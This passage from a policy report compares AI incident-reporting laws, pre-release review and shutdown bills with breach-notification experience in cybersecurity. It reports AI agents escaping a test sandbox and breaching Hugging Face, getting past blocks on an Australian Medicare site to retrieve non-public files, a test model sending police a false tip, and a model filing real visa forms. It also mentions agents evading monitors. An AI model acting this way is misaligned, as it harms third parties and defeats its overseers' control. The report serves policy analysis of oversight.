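The other three episodes are further from California's definition. On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it was blocked on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got round the blocks, retrieved non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. S.B. 53 covers only deception aimed at the developer, and the agent evaded the Australian government's controls, so even a generous reading of "catastrophic risk" would not make this reportable. Moran's bill would probably cover it as unauthorised access.

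There were also some apparent near misses. The research group Transluce found agents probing for weaknesses at a university library in New Mexico, the website Data USA and an Australian health institute, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). Transluce saw no successful break-in and linked only the Data USA and Australian cases to agents it attributed to OpenAI. No existing state law would require a report of such probing, although a company that received several such reports might have looked for a case like the Medicare incident.

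In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It misled the police and not Anthropic, so this incident too falls outside the deception category. If officers had acted on the tip and injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, although the model's behaviour would have been the same.

The visa applications are the hardest incident to fit under any of the binding texts. Hoefer recounts that the model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. The department processed none of the 20 applications and said its systems were never compromised. Because the form was on a public website, it is not obvious that the model gained unauthorised access to anything, so Moran's bill might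 miss the episode as well. The episode does look like a control incident under the federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary.

### When the developers found out

The table treats all four episodes as reportable and compares their dates with three deadlines from the laws and bills: 72 hours, seven days and 15 days, each counted from discovery. Those deadlines are for reports to an authority, but the table uses the date on which the developer told the affected party. That date shows whether the developer was ready to report by the deadline, but not whether it filed a report.

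| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the affected party | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 (alert), July 20 (link to the breach) | July 20 | Met | Met | Met |
| Medicare | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Unclear | Unclear | Probably met |
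| Visa applications | Between May and August | No date given | No exact date given; public by October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Philadelphia case, the gap between discovery and notice could be anything from a day to a little over two weeks. In the visa case, neither Hoefer nor MeriTalk gives the day Anthropic found the applications, so it is unclear whether the company reported promptly or waited for months.

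OpenAI's result on Hugging Face is good only if the count starts on July 19. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the internal server had crashed, they found that someone or something had taken it over with administrator rights. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

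Under a duty that covered control incidents without harm, any of these dates might have started the clock, and the length of the deadline would then have mattered a great deal:

- Counting from about May 26, even a 15-day deadline would have expired around June 10, a month before the breach.
- Counting from June 27, a seven-day deadline would have expired on July 4, but a 15-day deadline on July 12, with the agents already inside Hugging Face.
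- Counting from July 5, only the 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on July 8, would have produced a report before the breach began.

An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's responders had most of the facts on July 5 and still restarted the tests, and an official reading a summary might have been no more alarmed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp that the agents were communicating with one another, although another team had seen it weeks earlier. The reporting deadlines do not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's in such a case. If a deadline runs only from when senior staff understand an event, a company with poor internal communication gets longer to report.

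The Medicare case is clearer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. A 15-day deadline would have expired on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. OpenAI had meant to give agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A mandatory short first notice, with details to follow, would have removed that reason for waiting. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. The framework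 puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Still, a strict deadline would have shortened only the smaller part of the delay. Of the 84 days between the Medicare intrusion and the email, 55 passed before August 12. A 72-hour duty would have produced a report by August 15, even then 58 days after the intrusion. Most of the roughly two-month delay that the Philadelphia police complained about also came before Anthropic noticed. Getting companies to notice incidents sooner requires a duty to monitor agents and search old logs, closer to the EU Code's requirement that companies look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review earlier runs.

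### What a report would have told officials

OpenAI could have met S.B. 53's brief reporting requirements on July 21 with a few sentences. But according to Arnold and Llerena, officials would need to know how hard it was to escape the sandbox, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether anything similar had happened before, and whether any harm was continuing.

OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August report, including the most embarrassing one, about earlier warnings. But the report came 36 days after the first announcement, and no state reporting law required that level of detail. In the meantime, outsiders relied heavily on the victim, Hugging Face, which published a 23-page reconstruction in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction, but that its own account at that point was a seven-point update to an earlier post.

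The independent evidence is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13. That period covers the breach but none of the missed signals from May, June and July 5, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of how it handled them. An authority with the power to demand records could have chosen its own dates. Arnold and Llerena recommend such investigative powers because officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event.

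First accounts can also be wrong about the kind of event. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. California does not require developers to amend their reports, so the state could have been left with the first version.

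Even an adequate report can fail if it goes to the wrong place. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the flaw, the files involved and the limits of the damage, and offered a briefing, which is more than S.B. 53 would require. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and first held a technical discussion with OpenAI on September 22. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government caused some of this delay, but a designated contact for AI incidents would have shortened it.

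A report to California would not have ensured that the Australian government was told, because the state's law makes no arrangement for this. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to exchange information about such incidents, and they note that the EU's AI Act already permits this under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest a relaxed timetable for many reports, including those on events like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on repairs. That is reasonable for the full report to a regulator but not for warning victims, since the flaw in the Medicare website remained for at least four weeks after OpenAI knew of it.

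### S.B. 53's first year

No public count exists of the incidents that developers have reported under S.B. 53. Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports, gives no figure on its reporting page. Its first annual summary is not due until 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). The public cannot request the reports, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may contain redactions. OpenAI may therefore have filed a report on Hugging Face as a precaution without anyone outside government knowing.

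*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, a little over a year after the law passed, is the fullest review so far. Its summary gives no number of incident reports either. The study supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims, and credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois. But it treats much of the checking as work still to be done. California has yet to settle how to sort the incident information it receives, and the study urges the state to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. Contributors have since taken jobs at Cal OES, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the study reflects expert knowledge of the law but also some closeness to those who administer it and those who must obey it.

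The quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments have the same weakness as the incident reports, because a company can summarise only what it has noticed. This limits their use even for incidents like these four, which all involved models under test. OpenAI could not have included the Medicare intrusion in a summary written at the end of June, and would have included the message board only if the team that saw it had told the people writing the assessment.

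The first annual figure will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that serious incidents were rare, or that companies decided they did not have to report doubtful cases like the Hugging Face breach.

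## What do laws that regulate models directly require?

Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Direct rules on models in the United States are therefore mostly still bills, alongside a voluntary federal programme and state laws that require developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union requires providers of the most capable models to secure those models, and since August 2026 it can order a model withdrawn from its market. These rules apply at different points in a model's life, which matters because the agents behind the incidents of 2026 were all being tested inside their developers' systems.

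### Pre-release review

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA a say over which models reach the public. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. MeriTalk describes a procedure with five steps:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
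2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
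4. The NSA makes recommendations, which the developer must generally carry out before deploying the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The recommendations are binding in practice, so their effect on a release depends on what they can require. Adding a filter would delay the release by days or weeks, but removing a capability might stop it entirely.

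The final step protects developers from a slow agency, but it also makes the rule's effectiveness depend on the NSA's staffing. If several companies submit models in the same month, some may be released unexamined. The most capable models may also take the longest to assess, so the models that most need a review could be released before it is finished.

The review would have done little about the incidents of 2026. It begins when a developer plans to release a model, and OpenAI had not released the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. The NSA would also assess what a malicious user could do with a model. An agent that breaks into a company without being told to is a different problem, although a test of hacking skills might partly indicate the damage it could do.

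President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to frontier models. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In August the White House hosted AI companies to discuss the resulting framework, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

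The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause did not limit the government's other powers, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive against Anthropic. The order's testing covers cyber capabilities but not weapons, so it is narrower than the testing in Gottheimer's bill.

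In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer accepted that good actors had voluntarily worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he did not trust that this would always be the norm. MeriTalk reports that he also argues private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

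Other bills attach different conditions to release. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer complied with the rules on taking part in the evaluation, and violations would carry a penalty of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The developer apparently would not have to pass the evaluation. A stricter bill from December 2024 would have created a federal review office, set cybersecurity standards and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended.

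China already requires a check before release. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice the check mostly covers unlawful content, so it offers little guidance on how to test models for hacking or weapons risks.

### Required security measures

Security requirements can prevent someone from copying a model's weights during training if they apply early enough, whereas a review shortly before release comes too late. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty is binding, but the article does not specify what level is adequate.

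Commitment 6 of the EU Code of Practice sets out detailed security requirements for companies that sign the Code. A signatory must first name the attackers that its defences should withstand, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others it has reason to expect. It must then adopt the measures listed in an appendix to the Code, or others that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures include tracking every copy of the weights, preventing staff from copying them to devices the company does not manage, encrypting them in storage, and checking the background of people with access. The commitment applies throughout the model's life but exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

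In the earlier example of the contractor, one of these measures, a control on unmanaged devices, might stop the theft, whereas Europe's five-day reporting deadline would start only after the company had discovered it. The Code still leaves much to the company's judgement, particularly how seriously to take the threat from foreign intelligence services.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) has a more precise scale. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop, and gives a rough budget to illustrate each kind.

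| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
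| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company at SL3 should be able to stop the contractor if they acted alone. If a major intelligence service had recruited the contractor and made the theft a priority, the company would need SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take years and require help from national security agencies.

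RAND's levels are advice, and none of the laws described here requires a developer to reach a particular level. The regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined could make such a scale legally binding.

American state law relies on the developer's own plan. California's S.B. 53 requires a large developer to explain in a published framework how it protects unreleased weights, and to follow that framework. California can therefore penalise a large developer that breaks its own security promises. The draft federal Great American AI Act would also require a published framework covering the security of weights, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's requirements closely track the state laws.

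Measures that protect weights may also help to contain agents. For example, limits on outgoing network traffic make it harder for someone to smuggle weights out of a company and for an agent to leave its test environment.

### Shutdown powers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to shut their models down, and would let the government order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, the revenue requirement could exempt a new model until the January after its release.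 The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, and these updates could close the gap.

A covered company would need the technical means to stop running a model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These options matter if a hospital or power company depends on the model, because a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm.

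The Secretary would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The response must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to keep the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. It could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. Delay by officials would therefore favour the government, whereas under Gottheimer's bill it would favour the developer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

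Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The smallest companies the bill covers have $500 million in annual revenue, so defying an order for a month could cost them more than a year's revenue.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text further limits that power, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system and loss of control, all of which count even if they cause no harm. Loss of control is especially broad, since it includes a model pursuing a goal that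 neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, yet the bill might not cover that breach. OpenAI was running a structured test, so its lawyers could rely on the exclusion. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Even if the government won that argument, it could probably apply the bill only to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the research model was not available to customers.

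The bill would also require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is slow for a law that creates an emergency power. A model could keep evading its monitors for two weeks before the company told the Secretary, although the Secretary could act sooner on information from elsewhere. The list of covered incidents includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights but does not mention outsiders stealing them.

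Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a judge decide whether to halt a model. According to CNA, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These thresholds are much higher than those in Lieu's bill, but the court could act before any harm occurred. The draft would also bar every other part of the government from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in this limit because the government forced it to suspend its models for nearly three weeks in June.

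The European Commission already has a comparable power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. That power covers the European market, so it would not stop a developer in California from running the model on its own computers.

### What California vetoed and what replaced it

California's legislature tried to combine most of these rules in 2024. S.B. 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down and write a safety protocol. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage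 from a cyberattack. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. This, he said, might give the public false confidence while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their work led to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. S.B. 53 followed in September 2025. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown capability or audits, or ban the release of a dangerous model.

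California's reporting duty also became weaker. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft or escape of model weights if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under S.B. 53, a theft counts only once it has led to death or injury. The state therefore gave up this early warning, even though Newsom's objections had little to do with reporting.

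### The case for mandatory testing

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. Turan (2026) reports that his essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for aviation-style technical testing and auditing of frontier models, with legal authority to block or reverse the release of those that fail. He pointed to cybersecurity risks that had already appeared and warned that biological risks and risks from autonomous AI might follow. He also worried that a technology can change completely in the years Congress may take to pass a law.

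Anthropic's draft bill from October is more cautious than that essay. It requires testing and independent evaluation, but an evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the Commerce Department, which must then persuade a judge. A model could fall short of a high safety standard without posing an imminent danger on the scale the draft requires. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

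In *Check Before Launch*, written for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory review. He notes that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them, while AI companies can leave the voluntary testing programme at any time. He wants to raise the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He concedes that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical when he wrote in August, but says the underlying capabilities, especially in hacking, were already real.

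Sexton's strongest argument is that a statute would make the government's decisions more predictable. The government can already stop a release, as it did with Anthropic in June, but it has published no test that a developer can prepare for. Sexton suspects that a company's relations with the White House may matter as much as the evidence. A statute with known criteria would reduce that risk. He denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, but he also says a model that fails its review should stay off the market, which amounts to a veto exercised under published rules.

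Sexton acknowledges that choosing a reviewer is difficult. CAISI could use classified information, but frontier models appear every few months, and a government agency can take years to decide. Presidents could also misuse the power. Licensed private auditors might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Gottheimer's choice of the NSA avoids the problem of access to classified information but leaves the decision inside the executive branch.

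EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that company representatives opposed a longer review period in the June order because it would slow product releases. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the November elections. They also describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. The current bills will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

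### Does reporting come too late?

Incident reports cannot recover stolen weights. This supports security requirements but not the other direct rules, which would act too late. A pre-release review may take place months after the theft, and a shutdown order would stop the developer's copy of the model but leave the thief's copy running.

The risk of biological weapons is a better argument for pre-release review. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a single customer may be enough to cause harm, and an incident report would arrive after people had fallen ill. A reviewer who found this ability before release could require the developer to block it. This protection depends on the quality of the tests, and if they miss the ability, the public must still rely on incident reports.

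The American bills are poorly suited to agents that escape during testing, because Gottheimer's review would come too late and Lieu's shutdown power excludes structured tests. A duty to report control incidents could have applied from OpenAI's first warning signs in May. Mandatory containment standards for test environments might have prevented the escape, but neither bill would impose them.

Reporting can also help prevent theft, because a thief who fails at one company may try another. If the first company reports the attempt promptly, as Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require for credible attempts, the others can check their own networks for the same method. This would be most useful against the attackers that RAND places at SL5, since no developer could be confident of keeping them out on its own.

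## What have reporting duties and security mandates done in cybersecurity?

Notification duties have existed in cybersecurity for more than 20 years, mostly under laws on stolen personal data. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. There is less evidence on security mandates, which require companies to have particular protections before anything goes wrong. The closest American comparison is pipelines, where the government introduced both kinds of rule within two months of each other in 2021.

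### How breach notification was meant to work

A breach-notification law requires an organisation that loses control of people's personal data to notify those people. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes the two benefits that legislators expected. People who were warned could protect themselves, for example by closing an account or freezing their credit report so that nobody else could borrow in their name. The publicity would also embarrass companies with poor security, and fear of it would push even companies that had never suffered a breach to spend more on protection, without the law having to specify security measures.

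Warnings help only if the people who receive them act. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), a study of a breach at a cryptocurrency-wallet company, cites earlier research which found that many victims ignore the advice they get, partly because protecting themselves seems like too much trouble. In one survey, though, 88% of victims said they had changed their passwords. Embarrassing a company works only if its customers or investors punish it. The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, argued that a notification letter is too little if breaches cause real harm and an unnecessary cost if they don't.

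### The effect on identity theft

States adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky and colleagues could compare changes in identity theft between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. They used the number of identity thefts that consumers in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in six-month periods from 2002 to 2009. Their model controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other laws against identity theft. The comparison could have been misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was already unusually high, but they found no sign that states with more theft acted sooner.

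In the published version, Romanosky and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average, compared with 5.7% in an earlier draft. This is a modest benefit from a fairly cheap rule, but the data have weaknesses. Victims often don't report identity theft, and 56% of victims in one survey did not know how the thief had obtained their details. The FTC's figures also combine thefts that began with a company's breach and those that began with a lost wallet, though Romanosky and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate less precise without biasing it. The study can't show whether thefts fell because consumers took precautions or because companies improved their security.

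Later work suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covered the laws' entire history and compared each state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before its law changed. Basic duties to notify consumers had a small effect. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, as did extending the duty to encrypted data. But where states made companies disclose breaches that posed little risk to consumers, reports of identity theft rose by about 5%.

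The rise could mean that people who receive too many letters stop reading them, as Cate warned. It could also be an artefact, because people who have just received a letter may be more likely to notice a theft and complain to the FTC. The result for regulators is easier to explain because, as Kesari notes, they can investigate a breach and recover damages, which few consumers can do alone.

### Whether companies improved their security

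Studies that directly count breaches disagree on whether notification laws reduce them. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws, and no later fall in the misuse of stolen data. They suggest this is because standards differed too much between states and too little information reached the public. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in breaches. It also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

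Romanosky and colleagues point out that recorded breaches rise after a notification law passes because companies must now disclose them, so they studied identity theft instead. If the same bias affected Greenwood and Vaaler's data, better reporting could have hidden a real improvement. The bias could less easily have produced the fall in identity theft that Romanosky and colleagues found. The evidence therefore leans slightly towards some improvement but does not settle the question.

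There is weaker evidence that customers punish careless companies. Criminals stole details of 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined debit card sales at 302 of its stores over the 20 weeks around the disclosure of the theft. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave only where a rival was nearby, so they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's with the other 114. They found no fall in sales. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 15%, but their estimate for store visits is more precise and leaves open a drop of only about 5%. The study covers one retailer for a short period.

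Breaches have mixed effects on other measures of reputation. In a sample of 43 companies, the Washington think tank FDD (2020) found that brand power and familiarity rose by 13 to 22% after an average-sized breach, presumably because the news made the companies better known. The same measures fell by 14 to 18% after 11 of the largest breaches. Fear of embarrassment may therefore help deter the largest breaches but do little to prevent average-sized ones.

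*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that companies with a high risk of a breach invested more in security when their state had a strict law. But insiders, such as executives, made larger trading profits after disclosure became compulsory, especially at companies that had not increased their investment. A duty to disclose bad news creates a period before the disclosure when only insiders know about it.

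### How the duties misfired

Lawyers now often run the response to a breach, and their first concern may be the lawsuit that could follow. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) attributes this role mainly to lawyers' supposed ability to keep the findings confidential. Attorney-client privilege can protect communications made for legal advice, so lawyers hire the forensic investigators themselves and may tell them not to write a full report or recommend improvements in writing. The study drew on interviews with companies' security teams, lawyers, investigators and insurers (Baker 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*), which can't establish how often this happens or how much damage it does. The problem is still serious, because the company may lose the explanation it needs to prevent another breach. Notification laws make lawsuits more likely by telling potential plaintiffs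 about the breach.

Overlapping duties are a second drawback. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, and that agencies had proposed seven more. A bank or hospital might have to describe the same attack several times, under different definitions and deadlines, while its staff were still trying to stop it. The department recommended common definitions and a shared form.

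Criminals have also tried to use a disclosure deadline as a threat. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV claimed to have hacked the software firm MeridianLink and complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the firm had failed to disclose the attack within four days. The SEC's four-day rule had not yet taken effect, so the complaint had no legal force, but it showed that extortionists could add a regulatory penalty to their other threats. This works only against companies that are hiding something from the regulator.

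China's rule on software flaws carries a more serious danger, because the state may learn how to break into a product while its users are still exposed. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, and repairs often take longer. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of previously unknown flaws by hackers based in China. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and outsiders cannot trace individual attacks back to reports. But a government that receives reports of flaws and also employs hackers has a clear conflict of interest.

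### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel on the US East Coast, to shut its pipeline for several days. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial told the FBI, but the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the company had not contacted his agency directly. A notification duty could have fixed the reporting problem, but it would not have stopped the attack. A rule requiring a second form of identification for remote access might have kept the attackers out.

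The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, addressed both problems with emergency orders. Its first directive, in late May, required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and check their defences for gaps. A second directive in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of network design.

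Operators objected that the second directive was too rigid. Many of its measures suited office computers better than the equipment that controls valves and pumps, where an update at the wrong moment can interrupt the flow of fuel. TSA rewrote it in July 2022 to specify the results it wanted. Operators had to separate their networks so that a pipeline could keep running if hackers reached the office computers. They also had to control access, watch for intruders and repair known flaws according to risk. Each operator proposed its own methods in a plan for TSA's approval, then had to test whether they worked. The same year, TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. In 2024 it proposed permanent regulations to replace the directives, which it had been renewing.

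The pipeline rules can't show which approach works better, because the two directives came almost together and even a clear fall in successful attacks could not be traced to one of them. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) describes the same problem with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which combines breach notification with broader duties and high fines. The article argues that notification encourages better security, but accepts that its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the law.

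The pipeline case shows how the two kinds of rule fail. The reporting rule needed little more than a longer deadline, but the prescriptive security rule needed a fundamental revision within a year because TSA had specified methods without knowing enough about the equipment. TSA was able to revise the rule because it could amend its own directive and because engineers already understood the results it wanted.

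### The rules at the end of 2026

Congress tried to extend incident reporting to all critical infrastructure with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns about the Colonial attack and the SolarWinds hack, in which spies reached government networks through a software supplier. The law left CISA to decide which companies and incidents to cover. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

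Companies objected to the breadth of the proposal, and some warned that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The agency missed its statutory deadline and held further public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It sent a final rule to the White House on October 1. The White House was still reviewing it on November 11 (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review*, 2026), so CIRCIA's duties had not taken effect more than four years after the law passed. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that they will begin in early 2027.

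The rule may reduce some duplication. National Law Review explains that companies could skip a report to CISA if they had already reported to another agency that had an information-sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

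The SEC's rule serves investors. A listed company has four business days to disclose a cyber incident after the company itself decides that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. In 2025 American banking groups asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, partly because criminals had tried to exploit it.

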